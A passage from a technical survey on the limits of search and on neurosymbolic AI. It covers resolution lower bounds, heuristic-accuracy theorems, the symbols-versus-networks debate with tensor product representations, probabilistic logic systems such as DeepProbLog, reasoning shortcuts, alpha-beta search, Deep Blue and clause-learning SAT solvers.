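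*Lower Bounds for Resolution* (Worrell, 2024) gives a short proof that every such derivation has at least 2^(n/21) steps. The proof considers only the near-solutions that put one pigeon in each box and leave one pigeon out. In these, "pigeon 3 is not in box 5" means the same as "some other pigeon is in box 5", so every clause can be rewritten as a list of pigeon–box pairs, at least one of which must hold.

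Each clause then gets a weight, which is the smallest number of pigeons one would have to house to guarantee the clause is true. The starting clauses weigh at most 1 and the empty clause weighs n. A derived clause never weighs more than its two parents combined, so the weight cannot go from under n/3 to over 2n/3 in one step, and some clause must weigh between n/3 and 2n/3.

That clause has to be very long. Let w be its weight, and take a group of w pigeons that guarantee the clause. For each pigeon in the group, some near-solution leaves that pigeon out and makes the clause false. If the omitted pigeon takes the box of any pigeon outside the group, the clause becomes true, so the clause must list the new pair. The clause therefore lists at least w(n − w) pairs, which is at least 2n²/9.

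The last step shows that the proof has many long clauses, meaning clauses that list at least n²/8 pairs. There are fewer than n² pairs, so some pair appears in at least an eighth of the long clauses. Putting that pigeon permanently in that box makes every clause that lists the pair true. Those clauses drop out, which leaves a proof for n − 1 pigeons with at most seven eighths as many long clauses. After n/4 such rounds, 3n/4 pigeons remain, and their proof must still contain a clause of at least n²/8 pairs. The original proof therefore had at least (8/7)^(n/4) long clauses, which is more than 2^(n/21).

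The lower bound on the length of a resolution proof is only two steps for 21 pigeons, but 2^100 steps for 2,100. It holds for every resolution proof, so no heuristic for choosing the next step, learned or not, can get below it. The bound also applies to SAT solvers of the Davis–Putnam type, because when one finds that a formula has no solution, the record of its search amounts to a resolution proof.

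Haken notes that extended resolution, a stronger proof system that can also introduce new variables as abbreviations, has polynomial-length proofs of the same formulas. Each proof defines a new arrangement in which the last pigeon is removed and whichever pigeon was in the last box moves to the box the last pigeon occupied. This reduces a problem with n pigeons to one with n − 1, and the step is repeated until only two pigeons and one box remain. For these formulas, guidance would have to suggest useful definitions as well as the order of the steps. Haken's theorem also doesn't apply to formulas that have a solution, which a program may find with a lucky guess.

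### How accurate a heuristic has to be

Heuristics were meant to prevent the explosion, so theorists also asked how accurate a heuristic must be to do so. Pohl (1969), in *Some Results on a Formal Theory of Heuristic Search*, studied a tree in which every state has two successors and the only goal is k steps from the start. The heuristic's estimate of the distance to the goal may be too high or too low by up to E, and the analysis assumes the worst case, in which the errors make the search examine as many states as possible.

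Each of the k steps on the correct path has one wrong branch. Each step down a wrong branch adds 1 to both the distance travelled and the true distance remaining, so their sum rises by 2. The errors can offset a difference of at most 2E, so A* goes at most E steps down the branch and visits at most 2^E − 1 states there. Adding the k + 1 states on the correct path gives a total of at most 1 + 2^E × k. With k = 20 and E = 3, A* visits at most 161 states, while a blind search may have to visit about two million.

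Greedy search does worse because it ignores the distance already travelled. Its score rises by only 1 for each step down a wrong branch, so it can go 2E − 1 steps before turning back. It visits up to 641 states in the same example.

In Pohl's formula, effort grows in proportion to the distance but exponentially with the error. Everything therefore depends on whether the error grows as problems get larger:

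| Distance to goal, k | Error always 3 | Error log₂ k | Error k/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 129 | 257 | 257 |
| 64 | 513 | 4,097 | 4.2 million |
| 256 | 2,049 | 65,537 | 4.7×10^21 |

Gaschnig (1977), in *Exactly How Good Are Heuristics?*, extended the worst-case analysis to errors that grow with the distance. Search effort stays polynomial if the errors are logarithmic in the distance, but becomes exponential if they are a fixed percentage of it. Because real errors need not be the worst possible, Pearl (1981), in *Heuristic Search Theory*, treated them as random. He found much the same result for A*'s average effort, which is polynomial if typical errors grow no faster than the logarithm of the distance and exponential if they grow in proportion to it.

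Even with a heuristic that is always within 10% of the true cost, search still takes exponential time. In *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, Helmert and Mattmüller (2008) analysed common planning heuristics and found that some usually give estimates proportional to the true cost, while others can underestimate it by arbitrarily large factors.

Exponential growth can still be manageable if the exponent is small. Dinh, Dinh and colleagues later proved in *The Time Complexity of A∗ with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces* (2012) that if an admissible heuristic is never more than a fraction δ below the true distance, A* expands at most 2b^(δd) + dN states on a tree with b choices per step, where d is the depth of the shortest solution and N is the number of solutions less than (1 + δ)d steps deep. With 10 choices at each of 20 steps,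 an error of at most 10% and a single solution, the bound is 220 states instead of 10^20. A million solutions of nearly the best length would raise it to about 20 million. For search guided by a policy, comparable bounds depend on the probability the policy gives to a solution.

### An easy task that defeats an almost perfect heuristic

Planning problems often have enormous numbers of good solutions, and Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, showed how badly this can affect A*. One of their examples is Gripper, a standard test problem in which a robot with two arms moves n balls from one room to another. Picking up a ball, putting one down and changing rooms each count as one step. The problem is easy for a person to solve. With four balls, the robot takes five steps to pick up two, carry them to the other room and put them down. It then goes back and does the same with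 the other two, for a total of 11 steps.

Helmert and Röger supposed that A* had a heuristic equal to the true number of remaining steps minus a small constant, say 1. When the robot's arms are empty, the state depends on which balls it has already moved. The n balls have 2^n subsets, half of which contain an even number of balls. The robot can move the pairs in any order, so each of these 2^(n−1) subsets occurs in some shortest plan. In the four-ball task, A* therefore gives each of the corresponding states an f of 10 and has to expand them all before it can return an 11-step plan.

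Including those in which the robot is holding balls, there are 2 × (2^n + 2n×2^(n−1) + n(n−1)×2^(n−2)) reachable states. The 2 in front is for the robot's two possible locations, and the three terms in parentheses are for zero, one and two balls in its arms. For even n, A* must expand three fewer than half of these states with an error of 1. With an error of 3, it must expand nearly all of them.

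| Balls | Steps in shortest plan | Reachable states | Expanded, error of 1 | Expanded, error of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 10 | 29 | 68,608 | 34,301 | 68,586 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

Pohl's formula gives linear search effort for a constant error, but it assumes a single goal and only one route to each state. Pohl acknowledged that real problem spaces usually don't meet these assumptions. In Gripper, the number of different states on shortest plans is exponential, so even a tiny error leaves A* with exponentially many states to rule out.

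Other simple tasks behave the same way. With a heuristic error of 1, A* must expand at least 103 million states to find a plan for moving the top block of a 15-block tower to the bottom. In an elevator problem with one passenger waiting on every floor but the lowest, A* with an error of 4 does almost no better than blind search once there are many passengers. Real heuristics are much less accurate than these imaginary ones. Helmert and Röger point out that, for the standard planning problems in which finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, computing such an almost perfect estimate in polynomial time would imply that P equals NP.

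The theorem covers only the search for a provably shortest plan. In the workshop version of their paper, Helmert and Röger (2007) wrote that the main difficulty is proving that no shorter plan exists, rather than finding the best one. Greedy search with the same heuristic would go almost straight to the goal, because subtracting 1 from every estimate hardly changes their order. Two of the best optimal planners of the time solved no more than 8 of the 20 standard Gripper tasks, and blind search also solved those quickly. A planner that accepted any plan solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

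Sliding puzzles have a similar gap. Finding a shortest solution to the n×n version is NP-hard, according to results that Bylander cites, but Dinh and colleagues mention a fast method whose solutions are at most 19 times as long as the shortest.

The theorem applies to methods that rely only on expanding states and on admissible estimates, so a program can also avoid the problem by changing which states it counts as different. If it treats the balls as interchangeable, it needs to record only how many are in each room and in the robot's arms. With 42 balls, this reduces about 4×10^15 states to 252, few enough for blind search. Improving the heuristic could achieve this only by making it perfect.

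### Typical problems and neural networks

Most of these theorems concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time method for SAT fails on some formulas, but those formulas might be rare or uninteresting. The proofs often use artificial examples, such as Cook's formulas, which describe the step-by-step operation of a computer. In a later commentary on his 1972 paper, Karp wrote that "the surprising success of many heuristics remains a mystery". SAT solvers have since become routine tools in industry.

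The objection applies less to the results on Gripper and pigeonholes. The number of balls completely determines a Gripper task, so its worst case and average case are the same. Pigeonhole formulas are also fairly ordinary, since any timetabling problem with one room too few contains one.

Developers could train a separate neural network for each input size, instead of relying on one program that handles every size. Each network's weights might capture something that no general program could work out in time, so neural networks might seem to offer a way around NP-completeness. Karp and Richard Lipton considered a similar possibility, in which each input size has its own short, fast program. The lecture slides *Circuit complexity* compare this to a chip built only to solve SAT problems with 100,000 variables.

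In 1980, Karp and Lipton proved that if such circuits of polynomial size existed for every problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy classifies questions by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". SAT is on the first level because it asks only whether there is a satisfying assignment. "Is there a first move such that, for every reply, White wins at once?" has the form of a second-level question. After such a collapse, a question with any fixed number of alternations could be rephrased as a second-level question.

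The proof starts with a question of the form "for every x, is there a y that passes some test?" A small circuit for SAT can also find the y, by fixing its bits one at a time and checking after each whether a solution still exists. The question then becomes "is there a circuit such that, for every x, the y it finds passes the test?" This puts "there is" first, and the same exchange removes alternations from longer questions. Most theorists think a collapse is unlikely, though they have not ruled it out.

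The theorem covers neural networks because a network computes its output with additions, multiplications and simple comparisons, which small circuits can perform. A network with polynomially many weights, each stored to a reasonable number of digits, is therefore equivalent to a circuit of polynomial size. Better training makes no difference, since the theorem is about whether suitable weights exist at all. Letting a network write out intermediate steps does not help either, unless their number grows faster than any polynomial.

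None of these results rules out a network that solves 99% of the formulas people care about. A checker could confirm a satisfying assignment from the network in one pass, but confirming its report that a formula has no solution might be much harder, because no one knows a proof system that always provides a short proof, and resolution is known not to.

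## Whether networks can represent symbols, and networks with logic built in, 1976–2026

The theorems about NP-completeness limit symbolic programs and neural networks alike. Researchers also disagreed about whether a network could represent formulas, sentences and other structured expressions at all. A network would need such representations to replace a symbolic program rather than just guide it.

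### Two hypotheses about symbols and search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the best-known case for symbols in their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. In the published version, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains expressions, built from physical patterns called symbols, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. If an expression stands for an object, the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. If an expression stands for a process, the system can carry out that process. General-purpose computers fit this description closely.

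Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis states that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organise a large enough symbol system to be intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything intelligent, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They compared the hypothesis to the cell doctrine in biology, and accepted that evidence could disprove it.

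The lecture's other main claim, the heuristic search hypothesis, is that symbol systems solve problems by generating expressions and modifying them until one meets the test for a solution. Such a search is always at risk of growing exponentially, and Newell and Simon held that the task of intelligence is to prevent this. On this view, an intelligent system uses what it knows about the problem to avoid most of the search that a less intelligent one would need, so a large search is not a sign of intelligence.

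Neural networks challenge the claim that symbols are necessary, because a network's internal state is a list of numbers with no obvious symbols or expressions in it.

### Backpropagation and distributed representations

Frank Rosenblatt's learning rule for perceptrons could not train intermediate units. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a solution that others had worked out earlier. It replaces the perceptron's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the error. It then works backwards from the output to calculate each weight's effect on the error.

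Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0 to an intermediate unit, whose curve turns a total of 0 into an output of 0.5. A second weight of 2 multiplies this, so the network outputs 1, but the correct answer is 0. If the error is half the squared difference, the error rises at a rate of 1 as the output rises. The second weight multiplies 0.5, so the error rises at a rate of 0.5 as that weight increases. For the first weight, the calculation goes back one stage further and multiplies the second weight, 2, by the slope of the curve at that point, 0.25, which also gives 0.5. Because the error rises with both weights, training lowers each by a tenth of its rate, to −0.05 and 1.95, and the output falls to about 0.95. Training repeats such corrections many times over many examples. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, it is not guaranteed to find suitable weights whenever they exist.

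One of the 1986 demonstrations used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", the network had to produce the right relatives. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, but all 24 units fed into a layer of only six. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network answered the other four correctly. Some of the six units now encoded a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family. The network created these features itself, whereas Arthur Samuel had to write out the list of features for his checkers program.

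The six units form a distributed representation, in which each person corresponds to a pattern across several units and each unit contributes to the patterns of many people. Similar people have similar patterns, so what the network learns about one tends to carry over to others.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that connectionist networks could not explain human thought. They began with systematicity, the observation that certain abilities always occur together. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They held that thought in general is systematic, including that of many animals, though critics doubted that animals' abilities are so regular.

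They then argued that symbols explain systematicity. If a thought is an expression with parts, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged, then the thought that Mary loves John requires only the same three parts as the thought that John loves Mary, in different positions.

A network, by contrast, may have one pattern for "John loves Mary" as a whole, and its design does not then require a pattern for "Mary loves John". Training it on both sentences could give it both patterns, but would not explain why minds always have both abilities, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later objected that symbols do not explain this either, because a grammar can easily be written to allow "John loves Mary" and forbid the reverse.

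Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network cannot account for systematicity unless it has structured expressions and processes that respond to their structure. In their view, a network that has both merely implements a symbol system, much as transistors implement a computer program.

### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied with a way to store structured expressions in vectors, which are lists of numbers. His tensor product representations, set out in full in 1990, describe a structure as a set of parts, called fillers, and their positions, called roles.

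The words "houseboat" and "boathouse" show why roles matter. Let the vector (1, 2) stand for "house" and (3, 1) for "boat". Adding them gives (4, 3) for both words, so the order is lost. Smolensky's method also gives each role, here the position in the word, its own vector, say (1, 1) for the first and (1, −1) for the second. It multiplies every number in the vector for "house" or "boat" by every number in its role's vector, which produces a small grid, and then adds the two grids.

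| | Top row of grid | Bottom row of grid |
|---|---|---|
| "house" in first position | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| "boat" in second position | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum, for "houseboat" | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| "boat" in first position | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| "house" in second position | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Sum, for "boathouse" | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The two sums differ, and simple arithmetic recovers the parts. Halving each number in the grid for "houseboat" and adding along the rows gives (2 − 1, 1.5 + 0.5), or (1, 2), which is "house". Subtracting along the rows instead gives (3, 1), which is "boat". The parts can be recovered exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

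A network that encodes words this way doesn't store a separate pattern for each combination. Once it has vectors for the words and positions, it can represent "boathouse" as easily as "houseboat", which is the kind of systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

The method can need a lot of memory. A filler of 100 numbers and a role of 10 numbers make a grid of 1,000, and each further level of nesting multiplies the size by 10, so a part nested five levels deep takes 10 million numbers. Later schemes, such as Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations (1991), compress each grid to a fixed size, but the fillers can then be recovered only approximately.

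In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that a tensor product does not actually contain the parts it represents, so those parts cannot cause anything. The written word "houseboat" contains the word "house", but the grid 4, −2, 3, 1 does not contain the vector for "house". They also objected that networks do not have to use tensor products.

### Looking for symbols inside language models

Smolensky had described how a network could store symbols. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, 2026) tested whether trained networks actually do so.

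In this method, researchers first guess which fillers and roles a network uses. They build a tensor product formula from those fillers and roles, and train its vectors so that its output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors. They then substitute the formula's output for the network's vectors and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

They first tried this on small networks that reversed lists of letters. A formula that recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list worked at least 99.98% of the time in all ten trained networks. A formula that recorded only which letters were present worked badly, as expected, since reversing a list depends on order. That formula worked well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, because the original order doesn't affect the result. A good match is therefore not automatic, and having more numbers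 to adjust does not by itself produce one. A formula with 729 roles did worse than the one based on distance from both ends, which had 21.

For their main test on language models, McCoy and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on arithmetic, logic, coding and language tasks. The model evaluated expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, chose the conclusion that followed from two premises, predicted the result of running a few lines of Python, and rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the problem at every layer but kept its vectors for the instructions. With the best choice of roles, accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any task. In this version, the vector for each word also recorded all the earlier words and their positions in the structure of the task.

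A formula might match the vectors without describing anything the model uses. To check, the researchers edited individual parts of the vectors. For −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position". If the formula describes what the model uses, the answer should change from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked about 98% of the time. The researchers could also move a word to a different position. After they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if it were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

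These edits answer part of Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. No single number in the model stands for "polite" as part of the subject, but adding the vector for it changes the output in the right way, so this part of the representation does have effects. The edits do not answer the complaint that a network need not have such structure.

A formula could also memorise a separate vector for each pairing of a word and a position, which would not be systematic. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairings out when they fitted the formula and tested it on those. If the model had no general way of combining words with positions, the formula could do no better than chance, which is 1 in n! for putting n unfamiliar items into n places. It did much better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, so the evidence for separable symbols is weakest for arithmetic.

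The study has other limits. The researchers chose the roles by hand, generated the problems from templates, and used only tasks that a short symbolic program could solve perfectly. They described the vectors but not how the model computes them or what later layers do with them. About one edit in ten failed, which would not happen in an exact symbol system. The researchers favour Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them.

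Another result fits this view. They trained a small network to reconstruct complex sentences from a language model's vector for the final full stop. It reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's tidier vectors, though it had never trained on those.

Networks often fail to generalise as this structure would suggest. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen (2020), in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop structured vectors only for combinations that occur in its training. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong that networks must either copy a symbol system exactly or lack structure, but right that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity.

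### Rules as a starting point: KBANN

Other researchers built logic into networks from the start. An early example was KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), which Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier introduced in 1990. It turns each rule into a unit. For "A if B and C", the inputs from B and C each have a weight of 4 and the unit for A has a threshold of 6, so it is active only if both are true. KBANN then adds connections with weights close to zero and trains the whole network on examples with backpropagation.

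KBANN was tested on 106 short stretches of bacterial DNA, half of which were promoters, the places where a cell starts to copy a gene. Biologists' rules were too strict and recognised none of the promoters. A standard network made 8 errors when tested on examples left out of its training, and KBANN, which started from those same rules, made 4. The rules gave the network a better starting point even though they failed on their own, but the difference was only four errors. Training can change the weights so much that the original rules no longer describe the network.

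### DeepProbLog adds handwritten digits

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps its rules exact and separate from the neural network. The network assigns a probability to each possible reading of the input, and a logic program works out what follows from each one.

In the standard test, the system sees two images of handwritten digits and must give their sum. Its training examples include the correct sum but never say what the individual digits are. The probability of a sum s is

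P(s) = Σ p₁(a) × p₂(b), over all digits a and b with a + b = s,

where p₁(a) is the probability the network gives to digit a in the first image, and p₂(b) is the same for the second.

Suppose the correct sum is 8. The network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 1 and a 10% chance of being a 7, and gives the second a 20% chance of being a 1 and an 80% chance of being a 7. The sum is 8 if the images are a 1 and a 7, in either order, so P(8) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Training adjusts the network to increase P(8). A small increase in the probability that the first image is a 1 raises P(8) by 0.8 times that increase, compared with 0.2 times for the probability that it is a 7. Training therefore pushes the network mainly towards reading the first image as a 1, even though nobody has labelled that image.

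### The explosion returns

Two numbers with N digits each take 2N images, which have 10^(2N) possible readings. Up to 10^N of these readings give the same sum. In two-digit addition, for instance, 100 pairs of numbers add up to 99, from 0 + 99 to 99 + 0.

Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, compared DeepProbLog with a new exact method. Like the Davis–Putnam procedure for SAT, DPNL settles one variable at a time, in this case the digit in one image. After each choice it checks whether all or none of the remaining possibilities give the target sum, and if so, it can handle them all at once.

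| Digits per number | Possible readings | Most readings for one sum | DeepProbLog, time per example | DPNL, time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 100 | 0.48 s | 0.03 s |
| 3 | 10^6 | 1,000 | timed out | 0.48 s |
| 4 | 10^8 | 10,000 | timed out | 6.1 s |
| 8 | 10^16 | 100 million | timed out | timed out |

DPNL is much faster, but its time still grows by a factor of 13 to 16 for each extra digit.

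This growth comes from the method, not from addition itself. People add one column at a time and remember only the carry. A program can do the same with probabilities. After each column, it records how likely it is that the digits so far match the sum with a carry of 0, and how likely with a carry of 1. Each column has 10 × 10 digit pairs and 2 possible incoming carries, or 200 cases, so eight columns need 1,600 cases instead of 10^16 readings. Like treating the balls in Gripper as interchangeable, this saves work by merging possibilities whose differences don't affect the rest of the problem. *Casper* (2026) tests hybrid systems on numbers of up to 256 digits.

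Many problems are harder to divide into parts. A 9×9 Sudoku grid has 9^81 (about 2×10^77) possible fillings, of which about 6.67×10^21 obey the rules. To find the probability that a grid of handwritten digits is valid, an exact method has to add the probabilities of all the valid fillings. DeepProbLog uses knowledge compilation, which rewrites the rules as a circuit of "and" and "or" operations so that it calculates repeated parts of the sum only once. But according to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no existing compiler can produce a reasonably small circuit for 9×9 Sudoku in reasonable time.

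The general problem is #P-hard, where #P is the counting counterpart of NP. A program that can count a formula's solutions can also tell whether there are any, so counting is at least as hard as SAT. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. SAT is easy if every clause has at most two literals, but no one knows a polynomial-time method for counting the solutions.

### Logic Tensor Networks and other approximations

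Logic Tensor Networks, the other main approach, use fuzzy logic, in which a statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In the usual version, "A and B" has the value A × B, and "A or B" has the value A + B − A × B. If a driving system gives "red light" a value of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a value of 0.2, then "red light or pedestrian" is 0.92. Training penalises the network more when its outputs make the rules less true.

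This generally avoids adding up every combination, although *Π-NeSy* (2025) points out that the computation in Logic Tensor Networks still grows exponentially for multi-digit addition, because they list all the possible sums. The values can also depend on how someone writes a rule. If A is 0.5, then "A and A" is 0.25, although it means the same thing as A.

A related shortcut treats the rules as independent and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a network gives each of three cells in a Sudoku row a 50% chance of being a 1 and a 50% chance of being a 2. Each pair of cells has a 50% chance of being different, so multiplying the probabilities for the three pairs gives a 12.5% chance that all three cells are different. But three cells containing only 1s and 2s cannot all be different, so the true probability is zero.

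*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* keeps the rules together and compresses them by representing the enormous table of valid and invalid fillings as a chain of small matrices. Each cell has one matrix for each value it can take, and multiplying the matrices for the chosen values gives the table's entry for that filling. Combining two rules multiplies the sizes of their matrices, so the method drops the least important information after each combination. Its probabilities were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods. This accuracy also improved learning on tasks with closely connected rules, though cruder approximations often train networks well enough. *EM-NeSy* (2026), which scaled to problems where exact methods timed out, found that learning depended strongly on the quality of the approximation and could break down if the approximation was too noisy.

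Other methods examine only the most probable readings. One version of DeepProbLog uses A* to find them. It reached 84% accuracy on three-digit addition in tests by Valentin and colleagues, but timed out on four digits. DPNL can also stop early and give lower and upper limits for the true probability, based on how much it has not yet examined. Stopping early cut the time per example on four-digit addition from 6.1 to 0.27 seconds, with accuracy almost unchanged at 83%. On eight digits, accuracy averaged 72% but varied greatly between runs.

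A-NeSI instead trains a second neural network to predict the result of the calculation. It reached 70% on eight digits in about a hundredth of DPNL's time, but without any limits on the error. In deciding whether 9×9 grids of handwritten digits were valid, DPNL scored 76% and A-NeSI 72%, both with networks already trained to read digits. An ordinary image-recognition network scored 51%, about the same as random guessing (50%), so the rules helped.

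### Right answers from wrong concepts

Even exact calculation does not ensure that a network learns what its developers intended. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning shortcuts, in which a system follows all the rules and gives correct answers but misidentifies the concepts behind those answers.

Their simplest example has two training sums with handwritten digits, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could get both sums right by reading the digits correctly, but also by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Ten readings of the first pair and six of the second fit the sums, which makes 60 combinations, and only one is correct. A network that learned the wrong readings in this example would output 10 for 5 + 2. More varied examples can remove the ambiguity. For instance, if the training data include the sum of each digit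 with itself, only the correct readings fit.

In other tasks, more data of the same type may not help. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights will still always stop correctly, so measuring its accuracy won't reveal the mistake. The mistake becomes dangerous if developers reuse the network with a new rule, such as one that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

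Checking a set of rules for shortcuts is a search problem. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, considered four types of image that should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only rules are that the first and last add up to 3, and so do the middle two. There are eight ways to match each type to a different number that satisfy both rules. If a person labels one of the middle images, two of these remain, and labelling the first image as well leaves only the correct one.

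They proved that deciding whether rules exclude every shortcut is coNP-complete, or as hard as showing that a formula has no solution. A single alternative reading proves that a shortcut exists, but proving that none exists may require ruling out exponentially many readings. Ten digits have only 10! (about 3.6 million) one-to-one readings, so checking them all is practical.

Labelling some of the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it gives up part of the benefit of learning from final answers alone. Developers can also train one network on several tasks with different rules, so that a wrong reading that works for one task fails on another. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, found that the way a system connects its rules to the network also affects whether the network learns a wrong reading. But if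 the rules and examples allow several readings, a different design can make the intended one more likely but can't guarantee it.

A more modest aim is for the system to indicate when it is uncertain. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes one method, BEARS, which trains several networks to interpret the same input differently. If some classify an image as a pedestrian and others as a red light, yet all give the right answer, the training examples do not determine which concept is correct.

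## Symbolic search that scaled without neural networks, 1990–2016

Between 1990 and 2016, programs without neural networks beat the world chess champion, became standard tools for checking computer chips, and settled an open question in mathematics. The search spaces were far too large to examine one candidate at a time, so the programs proved that they could skip most candidates, or used estimates that suited the problems people gave them.

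### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers invented independently in the 1950s and 1960s, gives the same answer as Shannon's minimax procedure but examines fewer positions. In Shannon's example, White's three moves score +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies. The program scores the first move at +1. If the first reply it examines to the second move leads to −7, it can skip the other replies, because they can't raise that move's score above −7 and White already has a move worth +1.

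Suppose each position has b moves, the program looks d moves ahead (an even number, counting each side's moves separately), and it always examines the best move first. To show that White can get at least a certain score, it must consider one White move in each position but every Black reply, which comes to b^(d/2) final positions. To show that White can get no more, it must consider every White move but only one good reply to each, which adds another b^(d/2). The final position reached when both sides play their best moves is counted twice, so the total is 2b^(d/2) − 1.

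With Shannon's 30 moves per position, looking two moves ahead for each side then requires scoring 1,799 positions instead of 810,000. Looking three moves ahead requires 53,999 instead of 729 million.

A program that examines the worst moves first saves nothing, so programmers worked hard on move order. A program might try captures first, or search one move deep, then two, then three, and use each search to order the moves for the next. By the 1990s, good programs examined at most about 50% more positions than the minimum. The number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, but a program can search about twice as deep with the same amount of work.

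### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. It ran on 30 linked computers, each with 16 chips built only for chess. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The machine averaged about 200 million positions per second, well below the combined capacity of its 480 chips. One reason is that alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors, because the program uses the score of one move to decide how much of the search of the next move it can skip.

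Deep Blue could examine about 3.6×10^10 positions in three minutes, the average time for a move. With 30 possible moves per position, examining that many positions would allow plain minimax to search 7 moves deep, and alpha-beta with perfect move ordering to search 13. Deep Blue also searched some forcing lines much further than others.

Hsu, who designed the chips, described speed as important but secondary. The chips' scoring formula had over 8,000 features, up from about 6,400 in the version that lost to Kasparov in 1996. The team added some of them to address weaknesses in the 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, and it adjusted the weights between games in the 1997 match. This fits Lighthill's view that chess programs owed much of their strength to human skill. But we can't tell from the match how much of Deep Blue's strength came from the formula and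 how much from the search, since it never played Kasparov with either one removed.

### How a SAT solver learns from a conflict

A SAT solver has to find an assignment that satisfies every clause of a formula or prove that none exists, whereas a chess program only has to find a better move than its opponent does. Solvers of the Davis–Putnam type guess a value for one variable, work out what follows, and go back to try the other value if a clause becomes false. Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, also works out why the guess failed and records the reason as a new clause. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced CDCL in 1996 in the solver GRASP.

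The following formula has eight variables, and so 256 possible assignments. A literal is a variable or its negation.

| Number | Clause | Number | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬E ∨ F | 5 | ¬A ∨ E ∨ ¬H |
| 2 | ¬A ∨ ¬E ∨ G | 6 | A ∨ B ∨ C |
| 3 | ¬F ∨ ¬G | 7 | A ∨ ¬B ∨ D |
| 4 | E ∨ H | 8 | A ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬D |

If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one has to be true. Applying this rule until nothing more follows is called unit propagation. When it stops, the solver makes a decision, which is a guess about one more variable. A possible run goes like this:

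| Stage | What the solver does |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Sets A, B, C and D to true, one at a time. No clause forces anything yet. |
| Decision and propagation | Sets E to true. Clause 1 then forces F to be true, and clause 2 forces G to be true. |
| Conflict | Finds that clause 3 is false, because F and G are both true. |
| Learned clause | Combines clauses 3, 2 and 1 into ¬A ∨ ¬E. |
| Backjump | Cancels the decisions on B, C, D and E but keeps A true. The new clause forces E to be false. |
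| Second conflict | Sets H to true because of clause 4, which makes clause 5 false. |
| Second learned clause | Combines clauses 5 and 4 with ¬A ∨ ¬E into ¬A. |
| Backjump | Cancels everything and sets A to false for good. |
| Solution | Sets B to true, which forces D to be true and C false. Sets E to true, which forces F to be true and G false. H can have either value. |

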